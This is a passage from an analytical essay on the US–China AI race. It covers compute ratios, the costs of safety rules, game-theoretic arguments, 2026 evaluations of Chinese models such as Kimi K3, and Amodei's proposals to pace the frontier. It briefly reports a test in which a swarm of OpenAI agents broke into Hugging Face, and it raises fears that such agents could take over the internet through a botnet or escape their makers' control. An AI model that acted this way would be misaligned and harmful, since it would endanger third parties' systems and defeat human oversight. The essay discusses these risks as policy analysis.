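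By the same test, the United States wasn't racing either. As the journalist on LessWrong pointed out, some American companies were, with varying help from Washington. If private ambition is enough to make a race, Liang and Yang are racing too. The companies differ in how much money they have. Scott Alexander notes in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that DeepSeek is far poorer than the American technology giants, so the government would have to lead a Chinese build-out on the American scale. Hass's Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) draws the same contrast between American private investment and Chinese state planning.

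Officials' beliefs therefore matter more in China, and those beliefs can change. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Rohit Krishnan calls Chinese disbelief in AGI "an unstable parameter", because the Communist Party has an extraordinary record of redirecting money towards whatever it comes to see as strategic. The evidence up to spring 2026 is good reason to think Beijing was not running a crash programme, but it is much weaker support for a policy that depends on Beijing staying uninterested for years.

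### Alexander's compute count

In November 2025 Alexander asked whether AI safety rules would cause America to lose a race with China, supposing there is one. He started from his estimate that America had ten times as much compute as China, which gave it a lead of one to two years.

The rules he had in mind were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. They would mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and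 delay would make the true figure about ten times higher, or 1%. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. The combined 2% would reduce America's tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

Alexander compared this with the effect of chip sales, using projections from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and it could fall to 1.7 if the American government allowed sales of advanced chips to China. Yet some of the loudest critics of safety rules, including David Sacks, favoured selling the chips.

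If each factor of ten in compute gives the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, then a fall in its compute advantage from *a*-fold to *b*-fold shortens that lead by log₁₀(*a*/*b*) times 12 to 24 months.

| Change | American advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | 10 → 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| Ten rules each add 10% | 10 → 3.9 | 5–10 months |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 31 → 10 | 6–12 months |
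| America sells advanced chips to China | 30 → 1.7 | 15–30 months |

The second row shows the case Alexander himself worries about, in which he might be wrong by a factor of ten and there might be ten such rules. Safety rules would then cost about as much as smuggling.

The calculation assumes a constant exchange rate between compute and time. Amodei's guess about costs gives the rate some support, since a cost that falls fourfold a year falls tenfold in about 20 months. But the rate would change if growth in compute slowed, or if AI began to speed up AI research. The two lower rows describe newly added compute, while the upper two describe all the compute each country has. A year of chip sales therefore would not cut America's total advantage to 1.7, and even coming close would take several years of sales at that pace.

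Alexander thought safety rules might even help America. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their model weights, and requiring chips to report their location would make them harder to smuggle. A small law now might also prevent a panicked one after a disaster. He worried more about laws such as Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. Those burdens fall on AI applications, the area where he thought China was most likely to win.

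His argument doesn't cover a one-sided pause, which would set America back by the full length of the pause. He replied that most people who want a pause want both countries to stop. But he noted in a footnote that a treaty stopping both countries from building AI would still let China improve its chips, so China would be in a better position when the treaty ended. He expected China to compete seriously on compute by about 2035 and probably to have the advantage after that.

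Krishnan agreed with most of these points but rejected the conclusion. He thinks that what companies spend on compliance is only a small part of the burden, because rules slow down everyone who has to work around them. About 2,000 of Facebook's roughly 80,000 employees work in its legal department, and he thinks they strain the business far more than their 2.5% share of the staff would suggest, though Facebook presumably finds them worth it. Regulation also tends to grow, as it did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

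Krishnan also found a tension in Alexander's assumptions. If AI will soon improve itself, even a small delay could be disastrous. If it won't, America has time for safety work, but applications may decide the contest, and compliance does more damage there. He thought Alexander was right only in some scenarios, such as one where the advantage in compute lasts and the rules stay light.

The 1% that lab employees suggested to Alexander already included delay, and Krishnan offered no figure. Safety rules would have to delay American labs by more than a year to do as much harm as the chip sales in the table. Nothing in the Facebook example suggests a delay that long. Krishnan's objection is stronger in a close race during an intelligence explosion, when a delay of weeks might matter.

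### Arguments that don't depend on the gap

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is a mistake even for the country likely to win. They begin with the payoffs an advocate of racing might assume, then revise them. The numbers below are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
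| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

The original numbers make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. The two philosophers lower the payoff when both race because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and solving alignment would prevent only one of them. A rival could still start a war to avoid being dominated, for instance, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A race also leaves too little time for laws and treaties. Safety research suffers too, because finding out that a system is dangerous is of little use if competition keeps the lab from stopping. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

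They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. The winner might need a lead of many generations for that, and a rival that can steal the weights or attack data centres may never fall that far behind. The Lowy Institute made a similar point in January 2026, adding that America couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. This part of the case does depend on the size of the gap, since it is weaker against a rival that is far behind.

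Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With the revised numbers, racing is exactly as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and still better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. They respond that a country's choice affects its rival's. Racing persuades the other side that it must race too, while agreements with inspections and penalties can make restraint safer and bring other benefits. They also mention that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be worse than domination by a rival. If racing made such a catastrophe likely enough, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

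Writers also disagree about how bad domination by China would be. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong user asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under an AGI loyal to either government, and sees no obvious reason to prefer one over the other. For people who expect AI to escape its makers' control, the winner's caution matters more than its ideology. A party preoccupied with staying in power has a selfish reason to stop an AI it can't control, but its officials may be afraid to report that something has gone wrong.

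OscarD (2025) sides with America in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*. He tentatively expects that people could live fairly well in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party, but thinks it would miss out on the moral progress that open societies make possible. He argues that because America is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, and both countries would be racing recklessly with no time for careful alignment work. A large American lead could serve as a safety margin, though he doesn't assume that America would use it that way. He also acknowledges that China might by then have put its developers under central control, which would reduce the racing among them.

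## Closer Chinese models and the plans to slow down, 2026

In 2026, estimates of how far China trailed the American frontier ran from a few weeks to about eight months, depending mostly on which abilities people tested. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, had already shown that the gap was uneven. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government body that tests advanced models, found that it was the most capable model yet from a Chinese developer. These are some of its scores beside those of OpenAI's GPT-5, as percentages of tasks solved.

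| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 73.5 |

Anyone who turns these scores into a single number of months has to decide how much weight to give each row. The mathematics test was also too easy to show a large gap, since both models scored near the maximum.

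In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, put the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, at four to seven months. The first figure is for one model and the second for a whole class, so they needn't agree.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* claims frontier performance in coding, knowledge work and reasoning. K3's results on general benchmarks were close to those of the best American models. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that the gap could narrow to "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

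A week after the release, the two government bodies published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with much weaker results. In one test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into an attack and is scored on how far it gets. K3 scored 32%. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. The other test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

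UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they were comparing what the models can do, which is more than the public can get from the American ones. The simulated network had no defenders, so finishing the attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

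### Why the tests disagree

Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose the 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time will finish about one attempt in ten, as K3 did, while one that succeeds 98.5% of the time will finish about six in ten. The two models would look almost equal on a test of single questions.

Copying may also work better for some skills than for others. A company that trains its model on an American model's answers can learn only from the answers it gets, and the public versions have safeguards against hacking requests. The measured gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected partners. A comparison of generally available models leaves it out and so shows a smaller gap.

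### Anthropic's explanation of the small gap

In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) put American models "at least several months" ahead and tried to explain why the gap was so small when America had far more chips. It cited an analysis of product plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and those made by Chinese companies other than Huawei. China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need, and can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

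Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up by getting hold of American chips and models. Some of the chips are smuggled into China. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Alibaba and ByteDance also train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. This was legal because the export rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. To distil American models, the company says, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts and collect the models' answers in bulk. They also use American models to help with their own research.

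Anthropic thinks America could be 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 if the US government closes these channels. Otherwise, the company expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind.

Anthropic's evidence on chips is fairly strong, because executives at top Chinese labs also call the shortage of compute a chief constraint. The evidence on distillation shows that it happens, but not how many months Chinese labs gain from it. American officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build K3. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that proof was lacking and that K3 had real technical innovations. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whose models Moonshot might have copied, said it was too early to tell (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

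### What a compute advantage is worth

The May paper also says that most gains in AI have come from using more compute. Better methods matter too, but Anthropic argues that finding them also takes compute, because it requires many experiments.

This makes it harder to convert a compute advantage into a lead in months. Alexander's conversion in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumed that using more compute for training produces a better model. To the extent that compute speeds up research instead, it indicates how fast each country improves, not how far ahead either one is. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, guesses that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast.

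At that rate, the American lab would pull ahead by almost a year's worth of Chinese progress every year. But the measured gap stayed about the same. Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind in January 2025, and CAISI put it about eight months behind in May 2026. Either the American research advantage was much smaller than Parrack thinks, or Chinese labs were picking up a lot of American discoveries through distillation, published papers or other means.

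### Aschenbrenner's forecasts two years on

Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* that once the Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI, it would have "a clear path to being competitive". He expected China to compete by making enough of its own chips and stealing American algorithms.

The forecast about chips looks poor so far. Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's and, on the figures Anthropic cites, is falling further behind. The two weaknesses he had admitted, uncertain output and reliance on foreign memory, turned out to be serious limits. Chinese labs stayed close partly by using American chips, a factor he hadn't made central to his case.

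He was closer to the truth about copying, but he worried about spies inside the labs, while Anthropic complains mostly of distillation by people posing as customers. Locking down the labs, his highest priority, does little to stop that. Anthropic does not attribute the small gap to stolen model weights, which he feared most.

The government mobilisation he predicted had not happened by spring 2026. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, but it began its big chip programmes years before the export controls. The lack of mobilisation so far doesn't refute him, because he expected Beijing to act only when AI became impressive enough. He could still prove right if the models of 2026 convince Beijing that it has.

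### Amodei's condition

Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that in January 2026 Amodei still thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. But on 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. The other was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that a similar swarm, 6 to 12 months later, might be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

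Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to coordinate with China. He also asked the US government to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

In the second step, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains. If American companies are six months ahead, together they can give up at most six months. The idea of the lead as a safety margin is old, but Amodei is now willing to use a larger share of the lead than in 2025, when he talked of using six months of a two-year lead.

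Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. All the 2026 estimates of America's lead are shorter than that. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hoped to secure by closing off chips and distillation would be just long enough. Under Amodei's own condition, America can slow down as he wants only if the controls work or China agrees to slow down too.

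*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, rejected a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It outlined a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that if the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. A two-month delay is shorter than most estimates of the American lead, but a five-month delay would use up all or most of a lead of four to seven months.

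Lifland thinks the world needs many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and that America's lead is far too short to provide them. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and then try very hard to get a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing, so China's progress would set America's minimum speed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, however, agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also supports the three bills on chips that Amodei backs.

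Parrack thinks the condition measures the wrong advantage. He estimates that America leads China by only a few months in research but has nine times as much compute. If America let the research lead shrink, it could still match China's research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest to run AI. For example, if China had one unit of compute and used half for research, America could match that research and have 8.5 units left for other work, 17 times China's 0.5. That would be very reassuring in an ordinary military or economic contest, but less so in an intelligence explosion, where a slightly better model might be worth more than many copies of a worse one. Parrack also wants to use the time to secure the labs against theft.

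### Replies from Washington and Beijing

Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he sees AI leadership as a contest with China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said America would lose its edge under a moratorium. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei's condition is meant to answer this objection by having American companies speed up again before China overtakes them. But applying it would require someone to know how long the lead was. After K3, an official who looked at general benchmarks might have allowed a slowdown of a few weeks, while one who looked at hacking ability might have allowed a much longer one. The objection is therefore stronger against the longer slowdown Amodei hopes for than against his waiting period.

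Beijing objected that the plan would hold China back. The commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Both sides of the American debate want to contain China, according to Chinese experts in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

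These remarks appeared in the Global Times, a state newspaper, so they show what Beijing wants people to hear. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, also expressed distrust in a personal blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

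Xiang's complaint points to a real difficulty in the plan, which is that Amodei wants an agreement with China but also wants China to stay behind. Before the essays appeared, the EA Forum user alesziegler had argued that Chinese leaders might accept one ceiling for both countries, but had no good reason to accept a lower one for themselves. Smaller agreements that don't require either side to accept second place are evidently possible. In September the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

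### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He argues that a better model doesn't produce military power by itself, because somebody still has to build drones and train soldiers. He wants to know which abilities China would lead in, by how much, and for how long.

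Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that even if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily.

Bauschard's last argument is that China might strike first, against Taiwan or American AI projects, if it were about to lose. This argument is harder to answer, and Aschenbrenner had already conceded much of it. A lead of 12 to 24 months would give America more time for safety work but also give China more reason to act early. The EA Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, replying to an earlier essay by Amodei, goes further and calls great-power competition "suicidally reckless" if AI is as dangerous as its makers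 say.

### Whether slowing the leader slows the followers

The Substack post *America First* finds a tension in what American AI leaders tell the public. They say that China will overtake America if America slows down, but also that Chinese labs make progress by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, even without a treaty.

How much this helps depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose America is six months ahead, both countries normally make a year's progress in a year, and America cuts its own pace by half. If none of China's progress comes from copying, China catches up after a year. If two-thirds of it comes from copying, and that part also falls by half, China makes eight months' progress in the year while America makes six, and America is still four months ahead. If all of it comes from copying,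 the gap stays at six months.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how much American work contributed to K3's abilities. The post uses a rough estimate of the sources of those abilities, made by the independent AI researcher Gavin Leech, to suggest that the American contribution could be large. The post doubts that Leech would be very confident in the numbers and calls its own argument speculation. It also notes that Chinese labs have invented techniques that American labs now use.

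The argument is still awkward for Anthropic. The more accurate its May paper is about distillation, the less of its lead America would lose by slowing down, and the more cautious Amodei's condition looks. This doesn't apply to chips, because a Chinese lab can keep using smuggled or rented chips whatever American labs do.

### Cutting off rented chips

A rough test of Anthropic's explanation for the small gap is what happens to a Chinese lab when it loses the American chips it rents abroad. For example, a lab that had been releasing a major model every six months might then manage only one a year.

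The lab's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. Moving from six-monthly to yearly releases would therefore add three months to the lab's average lag, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last one did. The lag would grow further if fewer chips also meant weaker models.

The result may be hard to interpret. America is also trying to stop distillation, so a longer lag could come from either policy. If American labs slow down as Amodei wants, the lag could shrink even though the Chinese lab has fewer chips. The lab might also replace its rented chips with smuggled ones. The clearest evidence against Anthropic's explanation would be a lab that lost its rented chips, couldn't replace them, and still released models as often and as close to the American frontier as before.
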